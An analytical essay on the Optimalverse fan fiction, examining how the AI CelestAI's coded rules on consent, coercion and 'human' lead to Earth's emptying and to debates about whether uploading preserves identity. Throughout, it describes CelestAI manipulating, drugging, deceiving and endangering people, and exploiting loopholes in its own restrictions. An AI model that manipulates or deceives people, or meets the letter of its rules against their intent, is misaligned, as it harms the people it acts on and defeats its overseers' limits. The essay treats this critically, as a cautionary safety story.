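# The Optimalverse: the stories that grew out of Friendship Is Optimal

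## What is the Optimalverse, and what does its AI want?

The Optimalverse is a shared fictional setting in which an artificial intelligence, built to run a *My Little Pony* online game, persuades almost the whole human race to move into the game permanently. It started with *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella that a fan writing as Iceman published online in November 2012. Iceman later gave others permission to write in the same world, and the name "Optimalverse" covers both the novella and the fan stories that followed. The AI, CelestAI, takes its name and appearance from Princess Celestia, a character in the cartoon. Nearly everything that happens in the setting follows from a few rules that CelestAI's programmer wrote into it.

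*My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic* is a children's cartoon that the toy company Hasbro launched in October 2010. *The Herd and the Neighsayers* (Tottori, 2022) describes its main character, Twilight Sparkle, as a bookish pony who moves to a small town to practise the magic that Princess Celestia has taught her and to learn about friendship. The show unexpectedly became popular with adults, known as bronies, who write a great deal of fiction about it. Iceman published on FIMFiction, their largest archive, which holds more than 150,000 stories according to Wikipedia's article on *My Little Pony* fan fiction.

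Iceman also shared a draft of the novella on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss how to reason well and, very often, how a powerful AI might go wrong. Readers there helped edit it, and it went up on FIMFiction in instalments from 14 November 2012. According to TV Tropes, a volunteer-written wiki about storytelling devices, one of Iceman's reasons for writing it was to draw attention to AI research and AI safety. Much of the plot reflects that aim, exploring what might happen if a programmer gave a harmless-sounding goal and some sensible restrictions to an AI far cleverer than the programmer.

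### The game and its programmer

In the novella, Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an official multiplayer My Little Pony game. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading experts on AI, in a version of the early 2010s where the field is about thirty years ahead of where it really was. Her previous game, *The Fall of Asgard*, had an AI called Loki that began to show signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio shut it down. Hanna is convinced that somebody will soon build a dangerous AI through carelessness, and she wants a safe one running before that happens. She decides to build it as a pony because the pony game is the project she has.

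Hanna's hurry shapes the rest of the story. TV Tropes calls it tunnel vision, because she is by then rich enough to build whatever AI she thinks the world needs, but it does not occur to her to give it a broader purpose than friendship and ponies.

People play the game, Equestria Online, on a tablet called a PonyPad, which also lets them talk to CelestAI directly. CelestAI plays every character that no human is playing and improvises their dialogue, which many players don't realise at first. It also hands out badges for almost everything. Players can't buy anything with the badges, but they like to see their total go up, so CelestAI can use badges to steer what they do.

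### The rules, clause by clause

Hanna gave CelestAI a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The character repeats this so often that it becomes a running joke.

The "values" CelestAI satisfies are whatever a person cares about, not just pleasure. David, a lonely student and one of the main characters, becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks when he uploads, which in these stories means that CelestAI copies his mind into a computer and destroys his body. He can walk on four legs immediately because CelestAI gives every new arrival that skill. But he has to learn magic from nothing, almost certainly because he values working things out for himself. Lars, who works at the studio and cares mostly about money and status, spends his time after uploading on drink and sex. CelestAI even lets a few people die, if they ask and it becomes convinced that death would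 satisfy their values. It doesn't judge whether a person's values are good, and its drive to satisfy them has no point at which a person has had enough.

The phrase "through friendship and ponies" limits how CelestAI can pursue its goal. Taken literally, it means a better hospital or a pay rise wouldn't advance that goal unless it involved friendship and ponies. So everyone who uploads becomes a pony, and CelestAI adjusts their mind to suit, for instance by making them find ponies attractive. Sometimes it changes the world instead of the person. Ponies are vegetarian, for example, but people who miss meat can have plants that taste like it.

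To provide friendship, CelestAI creates friends for the people it uploads. It gives each person a shard, a part of the virtual world designed around one or a few people, and fills it with ponies whose characters suit them. David's girlfriend in the game, a shy pony called Butterscotch, starts as a character that CelestAI is running. When he uploads, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own and keeps most of her history, but removes the constant bullying. From then on the story treats her as a real person, and Iceman has said outside the story that CelestAI values created ponies as highly as humans. The created ponies are happy with their lives, but they exist to satisfy somebody else's values, and nothing in CelestAI's drive makes it consider whether that is a fair way to create a person.

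The consent rule is the best known of the restrictions. Before CelestAI uploads someone or alters their mind, that person has to agree, in speech or in writing. Very little else is required. The person doesn't have to understand what they are agreeing to, or be sober, as Lars finds out. The rule still applies after the upload. In the novella, Lars has a miserable first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realizes that it used the miserable month to do that. He asks for the change and gets it.

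CelestAI may not coerce anyone into uploading, but its code contains its own definition of coercion. Lars objects that manoeuvring people into a corner is also coercion. CelestAI answers that, under its definition, people choose freely if they make their own choices in a situation it set up, however predictable those choices were. The ban seems to cover little beyond direct force. Another restriction requires CelestAI to tell Hofvarpnir's employees only what it believes to be true. It can lie to everyone else but seldom does, because people would trust it less if they found out, and leaving things out works nearly as well.

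For CelestAI, "everybody" means whatever meets the definition of "human" in its code. TV Tropes infers from the plot that this definition concerns the structure of the brain. CelestAI never revises the definition and has no duties towards anything that doesn't meet it. A separate document for Iceman's setting, the *Rules of the Optimalverse*, adds several details that the novella leaves out.

### From a game to the end of the Earth

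CelestAI empties the planet because each step serves its drive a little better than staying put, and no restriction prevents it. None of these clauses is an instruction to do so.

A player with a PonyPad spends a few hours a day among ponies and the rest of the day somewhere CelestAI can't control. CelestAI also has to guess the player's values from behaviour. If a mind is uploaded, CelestAI can read all of it and design every hour of that person's life. So CelestAI invents uploading, and after that, it is satisfying the values of anyone still living in a human body less well than it could.

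CelestAI negotiates a deal that lets it offer the public emigration, the stories' word for permanent uploading. Lars dislikes the deal but goes along with it for the money and the credit. Many of the early emigrants are terminally ill and have little to lose. Others come for reasons that CelestAI has studied closely. With David, it exploits his failures at dating and tells him an unflattering theory about which men women want. The theory persuades him, though the novella takes no position on whether it is true.

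Meanwhile CelestAI tries to stop anyone from building a rival AI. Hanna had published her research, so other people could build one, and a rival with a different goal would threaten every human whose values CelestAI wants to satisfy. CelestAI hacks the websites that host the research and deletes it, and it persuades as many programmers with the right knowledge as it can to emigrate. It also destroys one such rival, which a depressed programmer made by accident and which was about to release a plague that would pull every human face into something like a smile.

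After that, each departure makes Earth a slightly worse place to stay, which makes the next departure more likely. Some of the people who leave had dull but necessary jobs, and the services they ran get worse. Money buys less because there are fewer people to buy from. Lars complains that he has grown rich from emigration and has nothing left to spend his money on. Everyone who leaves has agreed to go, and by its own definition CelestAI has forced nobody. Within a few decades almost everyone has gone, and the human species dies out on Earth.

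CelestAI uploads almost everyone, but it fails to persuade the last man alive. It can't upload him without his agreement, so it waits for him to die. This is probably the novella's clearest case of a restriction working as Hanna presumably intended. His death leaves no humans on the surface, so the Earth no longer holds anything that CelestAI's code protects. Shortly afterwards, CelestAI begins turning the whole planet, including every animal and plant, into computing hardware.

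More hardware lets CelestAI produce more satisfaction. It can enlarge the shards, and by the end of the story it runs all of them many times faster than real time. Its drive has no upper limit, so it always has a reason to convert more matter. It sends out probes that travel slower than light, and it is willing to wait the very long time they take to arrive. It converts the Milky Way, then other galaxies, and when the novella ends it is aiming to convert all the matter in the universe.

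It is unclear how much of this Hanna foresaw, though the answer doesn't change what CelestAI's code does. TV Tropes says in one place that the universe met its fate because Hanna forgot to consider it when she wrote the limits. Elsewhere, the same page mentions hints that she mostly knew what would happen and chose CelestAI as the best outcome available before someone else's worse AI won.

### The aliens

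The definition of "human" matters little while the story is on Earth, because it classifies everything there as anyone would expect. It becomes important when CelestAI's probes reach planets with other life.

In a distant galaxy, CelestAI comes across a species with six limbs. It remarks that most people would not regard these creatures as human, but they meet the definition of "human" in its code. It therefore has to satisfy their values through friendship and ponies, which it does best by uploading them. Uploading requires their consent, which CelestAI sets about getting, as it did with David and Lars.

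Other intelligent species fail the test. CelestAI gives their values no weight, and the ban on coercion and the consent rule don't cover them, because both protect only those who meet the coded definition of human. CelestAI takes their planets apart for the atoms, as it does with uninhabited planets, and the inhabitants die.

CelestAI gives aliens eternal life if they meet its definition of "human" and uses them as raw material if they don't. That test has little to do with what most readers would want to ask about an alien, such as whether it can think or suffer. CelestAI's remark about the six-limbed species shows that it knows what people mean by "human". A cleverer AI would know this no better and would still act on the definition Hanna gave it, treating the ordinary meaning as just another fact about how people talk. CelestAI can likewise understand Lars's objection about "consent" and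 "coercion" without being swayed by it.

Readers who know the genre are often struck by how close Hanna's AI comes to being designed correctly. *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post on the blog of an unrelated science-fiction setting called the Eldraeverse, describes the novella as a perfect example of getting a godlike AI's design wrong by only the tiniest bit. By that setting's standards, the humans were absurdly lucky, because their minds still recognisably descend from their earlier selves and they even get what they value. The post still calls for tighter consent rules, and for some check on the sanity and ethics of people's values before an AI creates new minds to serve them. The check on values would probably be harder to add than a requirement that consent be "sober and informed", because somebody would have to decide which values pass.

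### What the novella leaves untold

*Friendship Is Optimal* has a small cast for a story about the end of the world, and it spends most of its time with people who are close to CelestAI's plans or unusually easy to persuade. Other emigrants appear only briefly. One of them, a girl named Rachel, runs away from an abusive mother to an upload centre and becomes a pegasus called Almond Tart. Readers mostly have to imagine why hundreds of millions of fairly contented players agreed to upload.

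The story gives even less space to the people who said no. TV Tropes's list of its more frightening aspects includes the questions of what it was like to stay behind and watch civilisation slowly collapse, and what the inhabited planets went through as CelestAI harvested them.

Later stories fill these gaps. Defoloce's *Always Say No* takes place on an Earth that most people have already left. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, CelestAI recruits a former American soldier named Greg to reach people who are now willing to upload. *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015) follows Ryan Szilard, who begins to worry that Hofvarpnir is working on a general AI, though few characters in the novella worry about this in time.

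The body dies in the upload. The novella passes over this fairly lightly, though it matters every time CelestAI obtains someone's consent. Commenters on the story were already arguing about whether the pony who wakes up in Equestria is the person who agreed to go or a copy with that person's memories, and the Eldraeverse blogger was impatient with the dispute. Chatoyance wrote *Caelum Est Conterrens* around a woman named Síofra who has this worry.

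## What does Caelum Est Conterrens say about surviving an upload?

In *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens*, Chatoyance follows an ordinary customer through an upload. That same night, the customer asks whether she is still herself and decides that she is. Her reasons are weaker than she thinks, but she could still be right.

Chatoyance had probably begun posting Caelum Est Conterrens by the end of 2012, only weeks after the novella appeared, though people usually date the story to 2013. In the comments on Chatoyance's FIMFiction page, one reader of the first chapter is glad to have something to read over winter break. Another compares the PonyPad to the Wii U, a games console that Nintendo released in November 2012.

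The title is Latin for "heaven is terrifying". Chatoyance first put the last word in the wrong case. When a reader explained the grammar, Chatoyance admitted that her Latin was rusty and worried about having to redo the cover art. She also asked whether the verb should go at the end. The reply was that a Roman might well have put it there, but that leaving it in the middle kept the nod to *Friendship Is Magic*. The reader's own spelling dropped an "r", which would have changed "terrifying" to "grinding down", but the finished title has both r's.

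Chatoyance was already well known for stories about people turning into ponies. She set them in The Conversion Bureau, a world started by another fan, in which a magical Equestria appears in the Pacific and gradually overwrites a ruined, overcrowded Earth. Humans can escape by taking a serum that makes them ponies. TV Tropes contributors put her output at over 800,000 words and plainly dislike a lot of it, complaining that her humans are nearly always wicked and her ponies nearly always right. One of these stories, *27 Ounces*, hosted on the website Jenniverse, follows a single flask of the serum, and each chapter is about some part of being human that people lose or keep.

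So she had been writing for some time about what survives a change of species, and some of her cases are uncomfortable. In *Operation HLF Life*, pro-pony militants convert a whole fort of anti-pony fighters, who wake up and cheerfully obey their attackers. In *Teacup: Down on the Farm*, a convert has the memories of her hard life on Earth erased, and learns at the end that she should have kept them. But the serum transforms the body a person already has, whereas in the Optimalverse that body dies and either the same person or somebody very like her wakes up elsewhere.

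### Síofra and the game

Síofra Aisling is forty-six, lives in Berlin, and hates her job and her coworkers. She is thrilled with her new PonyPad. The game greets her aloud and correctly pronounces her Irish name, which most strangers would get wrong. Later, CelestAI tells her to go to bed.

She isn't very frightened yet, but some readers were. One found it disturbing that the game could pronounce her name correctly. Another saw no problem, since games are supposed to address the player. According to *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, the novella's readers had already split almost evenly over whether it described a utopia or a dystopia, and the same disagreement was starting here over smaller details. Most early commenters were delighted, and many already followed Chatoyance. One reader thought the story filled a gap in the novella by showing how ordinary players get involved enough to consider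 emigrating.

Another reader worried that Chatoyance would change CelestAI's personality to suit her plot. The archived page omits the commenters' names, but one reply is evidently Iceman's, because its writer accepts criticism for having written CelestAI to talk to every character in the novella in much the same way, when it would adapt to each of them. So a Celestia whose voice Iceman wouldn't have written still works, as long as it follows its programming, because it is presumably tailoring itself to Síofra.

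With Síofra, CelestAI is patient and motherly, taps her on the nose and offers to sing her a lullaby. Lars, the money-minded studio employee in the novella, would probably not get the same treatment. If CelestAI fits its manner to the listener, it may well fit its answers too, which affects how far to trust anything it tells Síofra.

According to Chatoyance's summary of the story, Síofra has two worries when she considers emigrating. She doesn't know whether she can trust CelestAI, or whether she can really understand what permanent uploading means. These worries are hard to separate, because CelestAI is the obvious one to ask about uploading. Síofra finds the decision difficult and is probably still afraid when she makes it. She walks past the plastic Pinkie Pie (one of the cartoon's main ponies) outside the Equestria Experience, where people go to upload, sits in the chair, and states clearly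 that she wants to emigrate.

### Ten hours

Chatoyance describes the upload in detail. Over ten hours, wires finer than a blood cell grow along the branches of Síofra's neurons to the synapses and record what is there. Larger tubes carry away the dead cells. By the end, a metal imitation of her brain fills the skull. CelestAI's machines then freeze the body, which the narrator calls an "empty", shatter it into powder, recover the metal, and put the rest into bags of garden compost.

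CelestAI throws away most of the recording before putting the rest into Equestria. It treats whatever all human brains have in common as a kind of operating system, which it has already improved on, and keeps only what makes Síofra different from everybody else. Then it repairs the damage to that part from tiny strokes and knocks on the head. This gives her back the half of her sense of smell that she lost as a child when she crashed her bicycle down a flight of stairs. Finally it connects the result to a pony body and wakes her under her pony name, Lavender Rhapsody.

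She wakes in a castle bedroom, among friends overjoyed to have her there. Her first meals are the most intense experiences of her life. CelestAI explains to her that food tasted much like this when she was small.

That night she asks CelestAI what she thought in the chair and whether she was scared, because she clearly remembers passing the plastic Pinkie Pie and almost nothing afterwards. CelestAI replies that her brain had no time to store those last minutes. CelestAI wasn't connected to her mind yet, so it doesn't know her thoughts either. It can only tell her what it observed, which is that she breathed deeply, her heart beat fast, her voice was firm, and she didn't clutch the arms of the chair. It says she was very brave, which is not how she thinks of herself.

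This is kind and may be true, but the only witness to Lavender's agreement is CelestAI, who made it with her and is free to lie to her. The missing minutes are a smaller problem. People lose that much memory to a blow to the head or a night's drinking, and nobody thinks that they died and someone else woke up.

### "Am I really still me?"

When Lavender finally asks this, CelestAI laughs and asks her name, then the name she used before. Lavender gives both names, as well as her former age and her opinion of her old job. She gets a little cross, because she remembers her whole life and suspects CelestAI is making fun of her. CelestAI tells her she has just answered her own question.

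Lavender accepts this. She decides she isn't a copy or a "p-zombie" (a being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing), and feels ashamed of making such a fuss.

She might have been afraid that nobody would be conscious after the upload, but the reader can see that somebody is, because the chapter is full of what Lavender smells, tastes and feels. She might also have been afraid that she would die and a contented pony would wake up with her memories. CelestAI's quiz can't rule that out, because that pony would also know both names and get cross at the same point.

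Lavender also relies on feeling like herself, and CelestAI has been adjusting how she feels. When Lavender marvels at how natural her hooves feel, CelestAI explains that it dealt with any discomfort before waking her, because feeling alien in her own body wouldn't satisfy her values. Feeling like a copy presumably wouldn't satisfy them either. Nothing in the chapter shows CelestAI removing that feeling, but if it had, Lavender would be just as confident. Chatoyance seems aware of the problem. Lavender notices that, oddly, having her thoughts read all day doesn't seem threatening, and tells herself that Celestia can only do good things, "Or at least satisfying things."

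### Chalmers on whether the upload is you

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) divides the question "will I survive?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. He is fairly confident that it will be conscious.

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time with electronic parts that do exactly the same job. The person behaves as before and still says they are conscious. If electronics can't support consciousness, it must either vanish when a single neuron is replaced, which seems very unlikely, or fade gradually while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds fading hard to believe too, because the person would be so badly wrong about their own mind. He concludes that consciousness most likely stays, and that a complete upload would have it too. Philosophers who hold that only living things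 can be conscious have to accept either the vanishing or the fading, or deny that electronics could do a neuron's job exactly.

However, being conscious in the same way as someone doesn't make you that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. CelestAI's method is to keep whatever makes Síofra different from other people, but a perfect twin would have all of that too, so keeping it may not be enough for Síofra to survive.

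The case that the upload is you also starts with slow replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months, and call him Dave*n* after *n* months. If each Dave*n*+1 is the same person as Dave*n*, then Dave100, who is entirely electronic, is Dave. To avoid that conclusion, you have to claim that one of the small replacements killed him. But the replacements can be as small as single neurons, and everybody loses neurons anyway.

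Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives it over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is instant uploading. If there is no speed at which Dave stops surviving, he survives that too.

Chalmers thinks the best reply is that gradual replacement has intermediate stages, which copying a whole brain at once skips. Each new part joins a working brain, and perhaps the person survives through these partly replaced brains. Similarly, a ship is arguably still the same ship after its owners replace its planks one by one, while a replica built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

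Síofra's upload is much closer to copying her and destroying the original than to Chalmers's strongest version of gradual uploading, which requires the person to stay conscious throughout so that there is one unbroken stream of experience. Her upload looks gradual at first because it takes ten hours and the wires imitate living cells as they spread. But Síofra goes to sleep, and her mind then exists as a recording, which CelestAI edits before running it.

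CelestAI's editing makes Chalmers's arguments even harder to apply to Síofra. They mostly assume an exact functional duplicate, but CelestAI has discarded most of the pattern it recorded. Chalmers thinks a person could survive having their mind rebuilt on a different design if it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. CelestAI rebuilds Síofra's mind all at once while she is unconscious, so someone could accept all of Chalmers's arguments about gradual uploading and still doubt that she survived.

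### If the body had lived

Suppose the wires had recorded Síofra's brain and withdrawn without damaging it. She would open her eyes in the chair, still short of money and with half a sense of smell, while Lavender opened hers in the castle. Both would remember the bicycle and the job, and both would pass CelestAI's quiz. But if each is Síofra, they must be the same person, even though one is at a royal lunch and the other is going home through Berlin.

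Chalmers builds the case against survival on a similar example, in which BioDave keeps the body and DigiDave is in the computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's friends and possessions because he is Dave, which would mean that DigiDave isn't. And if DigiDave isn't Dave while the body is alive, it's hard to see why destroying the body would turn him into Dave.

Some philosophers answer that it would. On the "closest continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Lavender would then be Síofra, but only because the machines destroyed the body. Many people find it strange that your survival could depend on what happens to somebody else.

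Chalmers prefers a reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed a brain whose two halves go into separate bodies and both work well. Neither resulting person is strictly identical to the original. Parfit thought this needn't matter, because the original is related to both of them in the way people care about when they hope to survive. In that sense, Síofra could survive both as the woman in the chair and as Lavender.

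Suppose that an attendant tells the woman in the chair that Lavender is settling in, and asks her to lie back down for the freezing. If what matters to her has already survived in Lavender, she would lose only the last few minutes. Most people would still refuse. An optimist could attribute that to an instinct that evolved long before anyone could copy a brain. CelestAI couldn't treat her as an "empty", because by its own rules she would still be a human whose values it has to satisfy.

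In Chatoyance's version, the upload destroys Síofra's body, so nobody is left in the chair to refuse. This removes the only person with a better claim than Lavender to be Síofra. It doesn't prove that Lavender's claim is good, though it is easy to mistake it for proof.

A critic who thinks that a person is a living organism has a simpler account. The organism called Síofra went into the compost. The critic can agree that Lavender is conscious, is a person, and enjoyed her dinner. They can also explain why she is so sure of who she is, since she has Síofra's memories and no others. They deny only that Síofra benefited from the dinner. On this view, someone who uploads to avoid dying makes a terrible mistake, and nobody in Equestria could tell.

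That critic has trouble with slow replacement, because they seem forced to think that Dave dies during a series of tiny changes that neither he nor his family can detect. Chalmers expects that this belief would look faintly ridiculous if gradual uploading ever became common. The critic could fairly reply that everyone would also be convinced if the uploads were very good copies.

Philosophers haven't settled whether you would survive an upload. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. About 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that you survive, and 31% that you die. Among those who held that identity depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival, while 70% of those who held a biological view chose death. Chalmers leans towards thinking that you survive destructive uploading,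 but he would hesitate before trying it and would much rather upload gradually.

### A very long life

Even if Lavender is Síofra on her first night, she may not remain Síofra, because she can now live for an enormously long time. The slow-replacement argument also works with years instead of neurons. Next year's Lavender will surely be the same person as this year's, and the same is true of each year after that, so the Lavender of a million years from now should still be Síofra, even if she has forgotten that Berlin existed.

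Chalmers mentions another view of such a chain, in which survival comes in degrees. Each Lavender would survive almost completely as the next one and much less as the ones far ahead. He finds this counterintuitive, and notes that by the same reasoning ordinary people might be slowly disappearing too, as the matter in their brains changes. That is easy to ignore over an ordinary lifetime, but it seems a fairly natural description of someone who has gradually turned into somebody else over a million years without ever dying. Whether it should worry Síofra probably depends on whether she mostly wants to avoid dying or wants somebody recognisably like her to be around forever.

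CelestAI's answer to Lavender depends on memory, which makes it puzzling that some immigrants are reborn as foals. Earlier that day, Lavender learns that ponies can have foals and worries that hers might be other human immigrants. CelestAI assures her that they would be completely new people, but adds that some immigrants have chosen to be born that way because they never had the childhood they wanted. It doesn't tell her how much such a foal remembers. Remembering life as a miserable adult would make for an odd childhood, but a foal that remembered nothing would fail the quiz CelestAI gives Lavender at bedtime.

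## How did other stories test consent and CelestAI's values?

Síofra was sober when she agreed to upload and had worried about it beforehand, but Lars was drunk. In Iceman's novella, he thinks Equestria is much too girly, but he drinks one of CelestAI's virtual beers at an upload centre and is soon too drunk to argue. He says yes, and CelestAI uploads him. TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page suggests that CelestAI injected a lot of real alcohol into his blood to make him easier to manipulate.

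People usually expect a person who consents to say yes, understand what they are agreeing to, and choose without being manipulated. CelestAI's rule requires only that the person say yes. Most courts would reject Lars's agreement, because he understood very little and CelestAI had drugged him.

His later request to have his brain changed so that he enjoys being a pony is harder to judge. He would have refused at the start, but after a month as a pony he knows what he is asking for and wants it. He works out that CelestAI planned his misery, but this doesn't change his mind, because he is still miserable and CelestAI still has the cure. A surgeon would not be at fault if a patient refused an operation and then agreed to it after learning how bad his illness was, but CelestAI caused his misery and hid the fact that a cure existed.

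TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a list of things that bother readers after they finish the story, points out that the rule is also lopsided. A refusal lasts only until CelestAI asks again, but a yes is permanent, even if shouted in anger. If people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying yes on any given day, about 97% of them would have uploaded after ten years.

### Greg keeps refusing

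Defoloce's *Always Say No* follows Greg, a former soldier who refuses to upload but escorts other people to upload centres they can't reach by themselves. Only about 55,000 humans are left on Earth, and CelestAI expects that to fall to 50,000 by the end of the year. When Greg asks why it has stopped trying to persuade him, it tells him that he always says no.

Many of the people Greg fetches are in no condition to weigh an offer to upload. TV Tropes' page on *Friendship is Optimal: Always Say No* describes a man who has almost drunk himself to death, and a dying little girl, Lydia, who is being hunted by feral dogs along with Greg. It also describes an escaped convict whom Greg knows only by her pony name, Red Pearl. He shoots her a second after entering the room. The wound will kill her but leaves her enough time to upload, and he and CelestAI play bad cop and good cop to get her to agree.

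Greg has an excuse, since Red Pearl had been planning to murder him, but CelestAI's is weaker. Its ban on coercion apparently doesn't cover a human who works for it, and it had let Red Pearl trust it without mentioning that Greg had a pistol.

At one point CelestAI remarks, "For my purposes, intent and consent need not be congruent." Consent here is what someone says, and intent is what they have in mind when they say it. If the two differ, CelestAI goes by the words, and could therefore upload someone who agreed out of despair or just to end an argument. This may be looser than the novella's rule for altering minds that are already in Equestria. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI can make those changes only if the person also wants them "at their fundamental level", as Lars did.

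Greg is rather confused about uploading. He sometimes suggests that it kills people, yet he believes he saves the people he takes to be uploaded. He also refuses to upload because "Nothing I can do in there matters." CelestAI could easily make him feel useful, but he wants to actually be useful. On Earth, the drunk man would have died if Greg had stayed at home. In Equestria, if anyone needed Greg, it would probably be because CelestAI had arranged it, and CelestAI could help them itself if he didn't turn up.

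Greg's usefulness on Earth is less secure than he thinks, though. CelestAI finds the people who need help and tells him where to get supplies, sometimes by searching the memories of people who have uploaded. Nearly every mission will either persuade him to emigrate or help CelestAI persuade somebody else. It is also building robotic ponies to replace him. When it tells him it has no more work for him, he tries to get drunk.

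CelestAI also pressures Greg more directly. It refuses to upload the dying Lydia unless he uploads too, but he makes it back down. He has leverage because, if she died, CelestAI would lose the chance to satisfy her values over a very long life. Later it tries to get him infected with a deadly strain of influenza during a rescue. When that fails, it lets an explosion take off one of his arms and part of a leg and blind him in one eye. As he is bleeding to death, a robot shaped like Fluttershy, one of the cartoon's main ponies, offers him a last chance to upload. Defoloce doesn't reveal until Chapter 12 that he survived by uploading.

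Whether this is coercion depends on the moment from which you judge it. A common way to tell an offer from a threat is to ask how the person would have fared if nobody had made the proposal. Just after the explosion, the robot's proposal is a generous offer because Greg will otherwise die, but judged from the day before, it is part of CelestAI's plan to make him upload or die. By CelestAI's own definition, this is still a free choice. Greg had agreed to the mission after repeated warnings that it would kill him, but he didn't know that CelestAI was planning for him to get hurt.

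After he uploads, CelestAI admits how far it went and tells him he has a martyr complex. He bursts into tears over his first decent breakfast in years.

CelestAI can also put pressure on people by doing nothing. TV Tropes mentions a man it leaves to die without medical help, and suggests that game theory could justify its behaviour. Life in Equestria is so long that a few extra years on Earth hardly count, so CelestAI should do whatever is most likely to make a person agree eventually. That doesn't obviously justify withholding medicine, because although fear might make the man agree, treating him would give CelestAI several more years to ask. Letting him die makes sense only if fear is more likely to persuade him than those extra years, or if CelestAI wants other people to see that refusing is dangerous.

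### What happens to everyone else

Each emigrant agrees only for themselves, and nobody asks the people they leave behind. In the novella, a restaurant owner uses a frying pan to smash the Pinkie Pie statue at an upload centre, then threatens Lars.

By the time of *Always Say No*, most cities are empty. Greg meets a former investment banker who is burning all the money he can find because he thinks it will help the economy. The banker tries to burn Greg too, and dies in the fire along with his own daughter, who had just helped Greg get free. A retired general, Hugo Pelwicz, remembers CelestAI installing an upload centre in one of his bunkers and persuading his soldiers to leave while he watched. The soldiers may have been glad to go, but each departure left Hugo with fewer people to stay for.

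Greg's parents have emigrated too. CelestAI lets him listen to them talking about him, but the timing seems too convenient to him, so he decides that CelestAI faked the conversation. According to TV Tropes, it could easily have been real. CelestAI also tells him that his parents ask every day when he is coming. He has no good way to check, and his parents' worry would put pressure on him even if it were real.

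CelestAI also controls much of what people know about the world they are deciding whether to leave. As society collapsed, several countries launched nuclear weapons. CelestAI diverted many of them, but a few small ones went off, and it kept this out of the news to prevent a panic. Greg hears about it only from Hugo. The news would probably have given people another reason to upload, so CelestAI doesn't just hide facts that count against its offer.

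CelestAI deceives a whole country in Eakin's *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat*. It deliberately leaks the location of one of its older server farms, in Topeka, to an anti-AI group. The group destroys the server farm, apparently killing a huge number of uploaded people, and the attack builds political support for a law called the PON-E Act. The ruins also help CelestAI seem less frightening than it is, because the hardware there was only two or three years ahead of what humans could design.

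TV Tropes calls the death toll "supposedly massive", and it would be strange for CelestAI to sacrifice people whose values it has to satisfy. It may have moved them first or kept backups. Either way, the people who supported the law because of the attack didn't know that CelestAI had arranged it. Their agreement is flawed in much the same way as Lars's, though CelestAI didn't need to get them drunk. Even the attackers were doing what they wanted. Years later, Greg cites Topeka as an example of how stupid CelestAI's enemies are, without knowing that CelestAI told the attackers where to go.

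### An expert who can't protect himself

In Skyros's *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, Latin for "the truth will set you free", CelestAI manipulates even someone who understands AI. Ryan Szilard, an AI researcher, correctly suspects that Hofvarpnir is working on a general AI, one that can think about anything and not just run a game, but this doesn't protect him.

Readers commenting on *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* describe CelestAI using Ryan as a pawn, apparently to track down other AIs, and then discrediting him. He loses his job and comes close to suicide. One reader thought this excessive, because CelestAI could have appeared on his computer and pleaded its case. CelestAI offers to bring back his dead wife, Amy, whose death he blames on himself, and he accepts and uploads. A commenter found his lack of hesitation believable, since he and Amy were both AI researchers and would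 have had no philosophical objection.

The marriage doesn't last. Amy, now a unicorn called Crystal Seed, asks CelestAI to expand her mind, and soon she can hold about seventy things in working memory, while most ponies can hold about seven. She teleports everywhere, makes a cup of tea in under five seconds, and talks almost entirely to others with expanded minds. Ryan, now a pegasus called Mistral, can barely follow her. He could ask for the same changes but doesn't want them, and he marries an earth pony called Pear Blossom.

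One reader thinks CelestAI knew from the start that Amy wouldn't make Ryan happy, but that getting her back would make him upload while he was vulnerable. If so, CelestAI could have kept its promise and still misled him about what he was getting. Ryan knew far more about AI than Lars did, but to avoid being misled, he would have needed to know what CelestAI knew about his marriage.

In the last chapter, Princess Luna visits Mistral. He knows that she can predict everything he is about to tell her, but he still wants to say it. That seems reasonable. A husband can often predict what his wife will order in a restaurant, but she still chooses it. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the prediction to decide which restaurants stay open, which is closer to what CelestAI did to Ryan.

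Luna also raises something like Greg's objection. Mistral and his friends have built an airship to explore foreign lands, and she reminds him that Crystal would call any knowledge they find there hollow. Even the word "zeppelin" comes from a German count who never existed in Equestria. Mistral admits he still thinks about this now and then, but the old world feels empty to him and the new one feels real. He wants to travel with Pear and get to know other ponies, and he can do both. His answer probably wouldn't help Greg, who wants to rescue people from dangers that CelestAI didn't invent.

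Mistral has no regrets, and that deserves some weight. But CelestAI had the power and the motive to make him happy whether or not uploading was a good decision. His contentment is evidence that CelestAI is good at its job, but much weaker evidence that the way it got him there was fair.

### Making people for other people

Pear appears to be one of the ponies CelestAI creates for the people it uploads, but she doesn't behave like a servant. She came up with the airship because she wants to understand friendship and see the world, and she and her brother were travelling long before Mistral joined them. However, Mistral discovers that he was getting restless too. CelestAI may have given Pear her wishes because they would suit him, even if she holds them sincerely.

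According to TV Tropes, Iceman has raised the possibility that if CelestAI uploads a rapist or a serial killer, it may satisfy that person's values by creating ponies who are perfect victims, some of whom enjoy what happens to them. This is harder to see as harmless than a case that ends in a happy marriage.

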